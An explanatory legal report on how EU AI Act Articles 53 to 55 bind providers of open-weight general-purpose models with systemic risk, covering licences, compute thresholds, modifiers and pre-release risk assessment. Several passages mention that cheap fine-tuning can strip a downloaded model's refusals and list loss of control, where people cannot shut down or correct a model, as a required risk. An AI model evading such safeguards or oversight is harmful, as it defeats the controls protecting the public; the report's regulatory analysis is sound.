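# Continuing EU AI Act duties for open-weight general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

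## What the Act requires and why open release gives no exemption

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act governs AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, with stricter rules for uses that could cause more harm. Chapter V governs general-purpose AI models, such as the large models behind chatbots. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many products.

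Chapter V puts its duties on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and can seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can classify other models as having systemic risk by decision.

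The Act exempts many providers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they release their models under an open-source licence. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and several of the provider's duties continue after others have downloaded the model.

### What a provider gives up when it publishes the weights

An AI model consists of a design, called the architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Before a person can use the model, somebody has to add hardware, an interface, instructions and often filters, which together with the model make up an AI system. One model can be part of thousands of systems whose makers have never dealt with each other or with the model's provider.

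Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model, and everyone else must send requests to someone who can. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers has deployment control, meaning it can log or refuse requests, close accounts, and replace the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that control over every downloaded copy. It usually cannot see who runs the copies or for what purpose, and a corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it. A user with modest skill can retrain a copy so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Deleting the files from the public repository stops downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies. If the provider also hosts the model, it keeps control only over the hosted version.

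Publishing a model is legally one way of placing it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a first upload to a public repository for direct download as an example, alongside access through a programming interface. The Act's definition covers supply in the course of a commercial activity whether or not anyone pays, so a model can be on the market even if the download is free.

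### The duties in Articles 53, 54 and 55

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model and sets out four main duties (European Commission, *Article 53*, official online text). The provider must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. It must give a second set of documentation to companies that want to build the model into their systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of copyright holders to opt out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training, using the AI Office's template.

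The two sets of documentation are for different readers. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the first covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The second is for system builders and covers the tasks the model suits, how to integrate it, its inputs and outputs, and the uses its provider accepts. The provider must offer this second set without being asked. A provider of downloadable weights does not know who its system builders are, so the practical way to comply is to publish the documentation alongside the weights and update it there.

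Article 54 requires providers established outside the EU to appoint, in writing, an authorised representative inside the EU before placing a model on the market. According to the copy of the article kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, the representative must check that the provider has written the documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, and respond to the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. For a foreign laboratory that releases weights and has no staff or servers in Europe, the representative may be the only person in the EU whom the AI Office can reach.

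Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track, document and report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

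| Duty | Any general-purpose model | Model under a free and open-source licence, no systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for system builders, Art. 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
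| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities, Art. 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, Art. 54 | Yes, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes, if the provider is outside the EU |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing, Art. 55(1)(a) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risk, Art. 55(1)(b) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
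| Tracking and reporting serious incidents, Art. 55(1)(c) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, Art. 55(1)(d) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

An open-source licence thus removes the duties to prepare two sets of documentation, under Article 53(2), and to appoint a representative, under Article 54(6). Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk. Article 55 has no open-source clause, so its text gives providers no basis for arguing that its risk duties lapse on publication.

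The wording of the risk duty suggests that it continues after the weights are downloaded. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market, or its use, and does not limit "use" to the provider's own servers. A provider of open weights can still argue about how much it must do, because Article 56, on codes of practice, calls for risk measures that are proportionate and take account of how risks arise along the supply chain. But this gives little support to the claim that the duty ends at download.

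Another open-source clause, Article 2(12), exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or the transparency rules. The clause covers systems and does not mention models, so a provider that releases both a chatbot program and the model inside it may be exempt for the program but still owe every duty in the last column for the model.

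### Why the exemption stops at documentation

Recital 102, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and a provider who publishes a model's weights along with information on its architecture and use already provides a high level of transparency. In its guidelines, the European Commission infers from the second reason that the exemption should cover only transparency duties. It keeps the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the provider respected copyright.

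The innovation reason cannot explain why the exemption ends at systemic risk. A very capable open model probably contributes more to research than a weak one, so on that ground alone the exemption ought to grow with the model's capability. The transparency reason explains the limit better, because publishing the weights lets outsiders inspect and test the model but does not show them what the provider found in its own tests, and it does not prevent harm. The duties to evaluate, mitigate and report exist because of what people might do with the model, and an open release makes it available to more people.

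Article 55 places the duty to evaluate the model on the provider, the only party that can do so while the model can still be withheld. Open release partly serves the same purpose, because it lets thousands of independent researchers probe the model, and they may find more than a laboratory's internal tests would. But that testing happens after release, when the provider can no longer withdraw the copies, and nobody is obliged to do it or to report the findings to the AI Office.

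The same reasoning explains why the documentation duties apply again. Article 53(1)(a) requires a record of the training and testing process and of evaluation results, none of which can be read from the weights. Lawmakers accepted this gap for small models but not for models with systemic risk, and the guidelines state that an open-source licence is not enough to exempt the provider.

### Which licences count as free and open-source

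Open-weight models have weights that people can download, but many do not qualify as free and open-source, which depends on the rights the licence grants. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the exemption is lost if any of these rights is missing. The weights, the architecture and information on usage must also be public. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build the model into a system.

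The Commission's guidelines name terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use;
- bans on redistributing the model or parts of it;
- a duty to obtain further permission once a product passes a certain number of users;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Developers of large open-weight models have often wanted such terms to stop rivals from using the model for free. Meta's licence for Llama 3, released in 2024, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence from Meta. On the Commission's reading, that clause alone disqualifies the model from the exemption, even if everyone else could use it freely.

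The guidelines are less clear about licences that restrict dangerous uses. One passage allows no restriction on use beyond requiring credit to the authors and distribution on the same or comparable terms. A later passage allows specific, safety-oriented terms against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A narrow ban on weapons development probably qualifies under the later passage, but a long acceptable-use policy that rules out whole lines of business is much less likely to.

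The provider must not take payment for access, use, modification or distribution either. The Commission reads payment broadly, to include free academic use combined with paid commercial use, support that users must buy before the model will work, and hosting only on a site that charges visitors or shows them advertisements. Requiring personal data in return for access also counts, unless the provider processes the data only for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. The provider may sell optional support, or a premium version alongside a free one.

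The provider of a model with systemic risk has the same duties even if the model passes all these tests. The licence affects those duties only if the model is no longer classified as having systemic risk. The provider may argue to the Commission that the model presents no such risk despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission agrees, the Article 55 duties end when the provider learns of the decision, and the licence then determines whether the documentation and representative duties end too.

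### What binds the provider and what does not

The Act is an EU regulation that binds any provider placing a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Its recitals help in interpreting the articles but create no duties of their own. The condition that a model be free of charge comes from recital 103.

The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines. A provider may interpret the Act differently, for instance on whether a user threshold stops a licence from counting as free and open-source, but it would then be in dispute with its supervisor, the Commission, and could win only before the Court.

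The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary. It describes specific measures for meeting Articles 53 and 55, and a provider that adopts them can point to the Code to show compliance. Both articles allow this only until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption. Following the Code creates no such presumption. It is good evidence of compliance but not conclusive, and the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

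Signing the Code still has advantages. The Commission has committed to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A provider that opts out of one chapter loses these benefits for that chapter. Non-signatories have to show that their own measures are adequate, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code, so the Code serves as a benchmark for them too. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

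### The timetable, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Chapter V duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission expected providers already training a model with systemic risk to notify it within two weeks of that date. The Commission had no power to enforce the duties for the first year, though the guidelines stress that they were law throughout. It also promised lenience to signatories of the Code, and would treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

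Enforcement, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. The Commission announced that it would pursue providers who were not fully compliant on that day. On this wording, it is not targeting lapses that providers had already corrected by then, although the guidelines do not rule out action over them.

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This date matters for open-weight models because a model that its developer replaced long ago may still be running on many computers. The Act makes no exception for models that are no longer popular or that exist only as other people's copies. Under the guidelines, a provider of an older model need not retrain it or make it unlearn data if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering that information would take disproportionate effort. The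 provider must disclose and justify such gaps in its copyright policy and training summary. Because the relief is tied to those two documents, it seems a weak basis for omitting a measure against systemic risk.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and entered into force three days later. Its best-known effect is to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those rules concern systems, and the dates for general-purpose models did not change. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, because the Omnibus postponed one part of the Act, added two new prohibitions,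 and rolled back nothing already in force. It lists the duties for general-purpose models among the rules that continue to apply.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes against the original wording and shows none in Articles 53, 54 and 55. It also shows none in the provision that started the model duties in August 2025 or the one that gives older models until August 2027. The Commission's online copy labels amended passages and has none marked in Article 53.

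The Omnibus did change two related rules. Under Article 56(6), the Commission now assesses whether a code of practice is adequate, taking the utmost account of the opinion of the European AI Board, in which the member states sit. Previously the AI Office and the Board did so together. The second change, according to Orrick, gives the AI Office exclusive supervision over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and the AI Office receives the serious-incident reports about those systems. A company that publishes weights and also runs its own chatbot on them therefore answers to the AI Office for both. When an unrelated company builds a product on the downloaded weights, national authorities normally supervise the product, while the model's provider keeps its duties for the model and answers to the AI Office for them.

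## Working out whether a model is covered and who answers for it

A provider has to work out for itself whether its model has systemic risk, usually before training begins and long before it decides whether to publish the weights.

The model must first count as general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it performs a single task.

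Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if its capabilities are high-impact, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers nearly always know in advance, because they reserve chips and money for a large training run well ahead. The guidelines therefore expect them to estimate the total compute before the run starts and to notify then if the estimate is above the threshold. In the notice, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

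If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must still track the model's compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the main training run, including work after release, as development of the same model. An open-weight developer could release a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, continue training it for later versions, and cross the threshold a year later. The full set of duties would then apply, whatever the model's licence.

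A provider gains little by failing to notify the Commission that its model meets the condition for systemic risk. The Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider for the failure, and the duties apply from the day the model met the condition.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It must supply evidence such as benchmark results, forecasts of results if training is unfinished, and details of the architecture, data and expected tool use. The Commission assesses whether the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. The duties apply in the meantime.

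Safeguards, whether existing or planned, do not take a model out of the systemic-risk class. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risks, and that the provider must continue to assess and mitigate them. The provider can count the safeguards towards its duty to mitigate. The rule is easy to defend for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

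Filtering one subject out of the training data probably does not take an otherwise leading model out of the class, because the legal test concerns the most advanced models in general. A developer that removes virology papers before training, for example, could still argue that the resulting model is less capable, and the guidelines invite information on data curation as evidence about capability.

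The more promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission judges a model against the others that exist when the provider notifies, and it expects the level of capability that counts as most advanced to rise. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model that would have been in the class in 2024 could therefore have a reasonable case for excluding it if the provider first notified in 2026.

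Open-weight developers have some evidence that their models trail the best closed ones. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the best open models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimates its own lag at three to six months in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The guidelines do not specify how close to the front a model must be, but a gap of a few months looks like a weak basis for saying that a model is manifestly outside the leading group. The argument would be weaker still for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A rough ranking in *Kimi K3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, placed it third among leading developers' models in July 2026, behind one each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

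If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. If it rejects them, the model stays in the class. The guidelines describe a later review only for models the Commission has designated on the Act's listed criteria, not for those that entered through the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider of a designated model to ask for reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, if it has new and objective reasons. An open-weight model that entered the class because of its compute may therefore stay there long after other models have surpassed it.

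### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, benchmark results and the kinds of input and output. In its questions and answers on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

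Under Annex XIII, the Commission also considers a model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of registered end users also counts. Hosted services have these figures, but nobody registers to run a downloaded copy, so for a model available only as a download the Commission would have to rely mainly on capability.

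The Commission also cannot designate a model that is not general-purpose. ESM3, for example, is a family of models for designing proteins, and anyone can download its smallest version. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a relevant type of input, but ESM3 does not work in human language, which the guidelines treat as the main sign of generality. The paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could take a broader view of generality. Until it does, designation can cover efficient language models below 10^25 FLOP but probably not specialised scientific models.

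### Estimating training compute

The threshold concerns cumulative compute, which means more than the main training run. The annex to the guidelines asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities:

- pre-training, the long first run on a very large body of text;
- fine-tuning and other later training;
- generating private synthetic data, including the samples the provider threw away;
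- training any existing weights that the provider merged into the model.

The provider can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, publicly available synthetic data, and the training of any larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned to imitate (distillation).

For many language models the annex offers a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct it.

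For a model with 10^11 (100 billion) active parameters and 3×10^13 (30 trillion) training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 3×10^13 = 1.8×10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes systemic risk. The annex allows an error of 30 per cent either way, but even the low end, about 1.3×10^25, is above the 10^25 threshold.

The annex's second method, which can serve as a check, multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the annex's examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, 1.8×10^25 FLOP takes about 10 million chip-hours, or roughly six weeks on 10,000 chips.

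The worked example counts only active parameters, whereas the annex's formula defines P as the total number. That formula is for some dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Most of the largest recent open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these models, the choice of parameter count can decide whether the compute exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Moonshot's report on an earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 1 trillion parameters in total, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training. Counting all the parameters gives 9.3×10^25 FLOP, and counting the active ones gives 3.0×10^24. The second figure is the right one, because the annex's general rule multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, and parameters that a token never reaches perform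 no operations on it.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in 2026, is so close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold that the counting rules determine whether it passes. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of pre-training, which gives 9.7×10^24 FLOP. Another 3×10^23, about 3 per cent more, would reach the threshold. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined their skills in one model through distillation. The specialists appear to be teacher models, whose training the annex excludes. The final model's training during distillation does count, and so probably does the compute it used to generate text to learn from. Whether the total passes 10^25 depends on DeepSeek's compute figures for that stage. The 30 per cent margin does not resolve this either, because the guidelines give no rule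 for an estimate whose range straddles the threshold.

### Who the provider is

Once a model is classed as having systemic risk, its provider must meet the duties. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository's owner. If a company pays a contractor to build a model and releases it under its own name, the company is the provider. Some open research models are built by consortia, in which case the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission decides case by case.

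Under the definition, a provider must have developed the model or had it developed. A person who copies unchanged weights to a second website has done neither, so does not appear to become a provider.

A developer can also become the provider before it publishes anything. The guidelines count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that in-house models are out of scope. An open-weight developer that runs its model inside its own products before release should expect the duties to start with that use.

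### Licences that exclude the EU

Some developers try to stay outside the Act by refusing to license a model in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a developer releases a model elsewhere and another company builds it into a system sold in the EU, the model then counts as placed on the EU market and its developer is the provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use inside systems meant for the EU, the company that built the system becomes the model's provider.

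Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) are the best-known attempt to exclude the EU. They withhold the rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. But the same clause exempts end users of products that contain the models, so an American company can build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app in Europe without breaking the clause. Under the guidelines, a developer has to exclude that use to avoid being the provider, so Meta probably remains the provider. The systemic-risk duties are not at stake with these models, because Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model Meta published in that series, has 17 billion active parameters and would need almost 100 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

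If the licence for a model with systemic risk excluded the EU completely, a European start-up that built a product on the model would become its provider. The start-up would have to evaluate the model and document a training process it had never seen, so its realistic choice would be to use a different model.

Such a licence would not keep the model out of Europe. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, notes that anyone in the EU can use Ollama, a popular service for downloading and running models, to get the Llama models that Meta withheld from the EU. A person who does that for private use does not place the model on the market, so nobody becomes the provider through that download. A developer that wants to rely on an exclusion would be safer if it also blocked downloads from the EU. Uploading a model for download in the EU places it on the market there, and it is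 awkward to deny this with a licence clause while people in the EU can still download the model.

### Modifiers and the one-third rule

People who download open weights often modify them. Under the guidelines, they become the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

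For the model in the worked example, a third of the training compute is 6×10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens, a large dataset for most purposes, at 6×10^11 FLOP per token would take 6×10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount that would make a company a provider. Almost everyone who modifies an open-weight model therefore falls outside the provider duties.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3×10^24, for models with systemic risk. This is lower than a third of the example model's actual compute. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore lower the threshold at which others become providers, although no ordinary fine-tune comes close to either figure.

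If a modifier crosses the threshold, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. The modifier's documentation needs to cover only the modification.

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification changes its risk, since a cheap fine-tune can remove the model's safeguards, as the next section describes. The guidelines partly allow for this by calling the one-third test indicative. In its questions and answers, the European Commission presents the test more firmly and tells developers that most fine-tuning will not bring them under the provider duties. A modifier who removes safeguards for a few hundred dollars can therefore reasonably expect not to count as a provider.

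The remaining question is who answers for the risks of small modifications. The guidelines justify the one-third rule partly on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This might suggest, but does not establish, that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and must allow for them.

The inference does not follow from that passage alone. If large changes are unforeseeable, some small ones may be too, such as a fine-tune on private laboratory records that the provider never knew existed. The guidelines also include only the provider's own later work in the model's lifecycle, and state that different considerations apply when someone else modifies the model. This counts against treating every derivative as the original provider's model.

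Article 55 gives better support because it covers risks that may stem from the use of a model. A provider that publishes weights knows that people will fine-tune them and that some will try to remove the model's refusals. If it leaves this out of its risk assessment, nobody else has a duty to assess it. The inference therefore holds in a narrower form, in which the provider has to treat predictable kinds of modification as a risk of its own model but does not become the provider of each derivative. The Court of Justice could still take a different view.

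### Open-weight models above or near the threshold

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of business secrets. Outside estimates depend on what developers disclose. In a survey from about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, most of them closed, and could not rule out another 22. Its figures for open models are often more reliable than those for closed ones, because the developers published parameter and token counts.

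*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model architecture, reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and that its weights have been public since 26 July 2026. The number of training tokens is still missing, and Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), left the details of training to a later technical report. K3 very probably crosses the threshold, which by the formula takes about 16 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 used 15.5 trillion and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 33 trillion, and K3 would reach 2.1×10^25 FLOP with the latter amount.

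The main European release of the period is Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral published in December 2025. Mistral reported that the model has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but it did not give a token count. Crossing the Act's compute threshold would take about 41 trillion training tokens, or about 78 days on those chips at 50 per cent utilisation. The model could be on either side of the threshold.

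| Open-weight model | Developer, year of weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figures | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta (US), 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision | Yes |
| Grok-2 | xAI (US), 2025 | 3.0×10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral (France), 2024 | 2.1×10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision | Probably |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia (US), 2024 | 1.8×10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision | Yes |
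| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China), 2026 | Undetermined; 2.1×10^25 at 33 trillion tokens | Formula, with parameters from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* | Very probably |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China), 2026 | 9.7×10^24 before post-training | Formula, with figures from *DeepSeek-V4* | Borderline |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral (France), 2025 | Undisclosed | Formula and chip count, with Mistral's figures | Unclear |
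| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China), 2025 | 3.0×10^24 | Formula, with figures from *Kimi K2* | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek (China), 2026 | 2.5×10^24 | Formula, with figures from *DeepSeek-V4* | No |

The four models that Epoch AI puts above the threshold all reached the market before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Grok-2 is one of them because, although xAI published its weights in August 2025, it had offered the model to users since 2024, and the date that counts under the Act is when a provider first makes a model available. Among the newer releases, the case for immediate duties is clearest for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is also too recent for Epoch AI's survey. It leads the open-weight models in Epoch AI's cyber ranking, so it would be a natural candidate for designation if its compute turned out to be below the threshold.

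Open weights make a developer's compute claim partly checkable. Anyone with the files can count the total and active parameters, but cannot tell how many tokens the developer used. Developers often do not disclose that figure. For example, Tramel's tracker of flagship open-weight models marks it as undisclosed for xAI's Grok-1. Cerqueira Da Costa argues that providers in effect declare their own compute and that regulators lack the tools to verify it. The AI Office can at least ask providers for information, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects them to have checked the criteria already.

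### Whether compute is the right measure

The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but uses it because providers can estimate it easily and before training starts. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, objects that a threshold based on a single number departs from the technology-neutral approach of the rest of the Act.

Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time, because better training methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute each year. For this reason, Epoch AI did not estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its benchmark scores. The model came out later than the models Epoch AI had estimated that way, so it probably used less compute than its scores implied.

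This uncertainty affects only part of the list above. Epoch AI often estimates the compute of closed models from their benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models of known compute. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 rests partly on this method, and an error of that size could mean the model is just below the threshold. The figures for Llama 3.1-405B and Nemotron-4 come from parameter and token counts instead.

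Critics disagree about which way to move the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing after DeepSeek had shown how cheaply a developer could train a strong model, saw a case for either lowering it to catch efficient models or raising it to lighten the regulatory burden. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to help local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, together with a mechanism for rebuttal.

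The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to how the Act classifies general-purpose models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

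Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would be the simplest change. No model in the table comes near that on the available figures, and Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it. The Act would then not presume systemic risk for any of these models, and the Commission would have to designate each open-weight model it wanted to keep in the systemic-risk class.

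## Deciding whether the weights can be published

A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess the risks before it places the model on the market. For an open-weight model, this is the provider's last chance to make decisions that apply to every copy. Until it uploads the weights, it can retrain the model, postpone the release or cancel it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should open an advanced model only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

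Article 55 does not prescribe a method for deciding whether the weights can be published, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides one in its chapter on safety and security. Signatories commit to completing it before release. They must have a Framework, the standing document on how they assess and accept risk, at least two weeks before release. By the day of release, they must normally give the AI Office a Model Report justifying their decision on that model.

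### The assessment

The provider starts by identifying the risks. Signatories must always assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where the model makes such attacks or accidents much easier or more damaging;
- cyber offence, where it enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
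- harmful manipulation, where it helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

They must also look for other systemic risks, for example to democratic processes or privacy, and write scenarios for each risk they identify. For an open-weight model, a realistic scenario has to include modified copies, such as one that a skilled group retrains and republishes for people who could not retrain it themselves.

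A provider cannot simply adopt an existing open-weight framework for this step. The most detailed one is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the developer Z.ai. It omits loss of control from its list of risks, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. A provider that has signed the Code must still assess loss of control.

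Next the provider analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, such as what other models on the market can do, and tests its own model. It then works out how harm could occur and estimates the probability and severity, either as numbers or with labels such as "moderate". Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider searched early and found none or the model counts as similarly safe (explained below). The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer that wants to upload the weights a week after training ends has not left enough time.

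The provider then compares the results with tiers that it set in advance in its Framework. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The comparison must include a safety margin that accounts for three possibilities: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the testers may have missed some of its abilities, and users may bypass the safeguards.

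Suppose a provider sets the threshold for a cyber risk tier at 60 per cent on a hacking test, and its release candidate scores 40. Testers retrain a copy, as an attacker might, and it scores 52. If the provider adds 10 points for what the testers missed, the total is 62 and it has to treat the tier as reached. The Framework sets out the safeguards the provider needs at that tier. If these include account monitoring, that safeguard cannot protect a downloaded copy. A provider that only hosts the model could start from a lower figure, because its users cannot freely retrain the weights and it can close their accounts.

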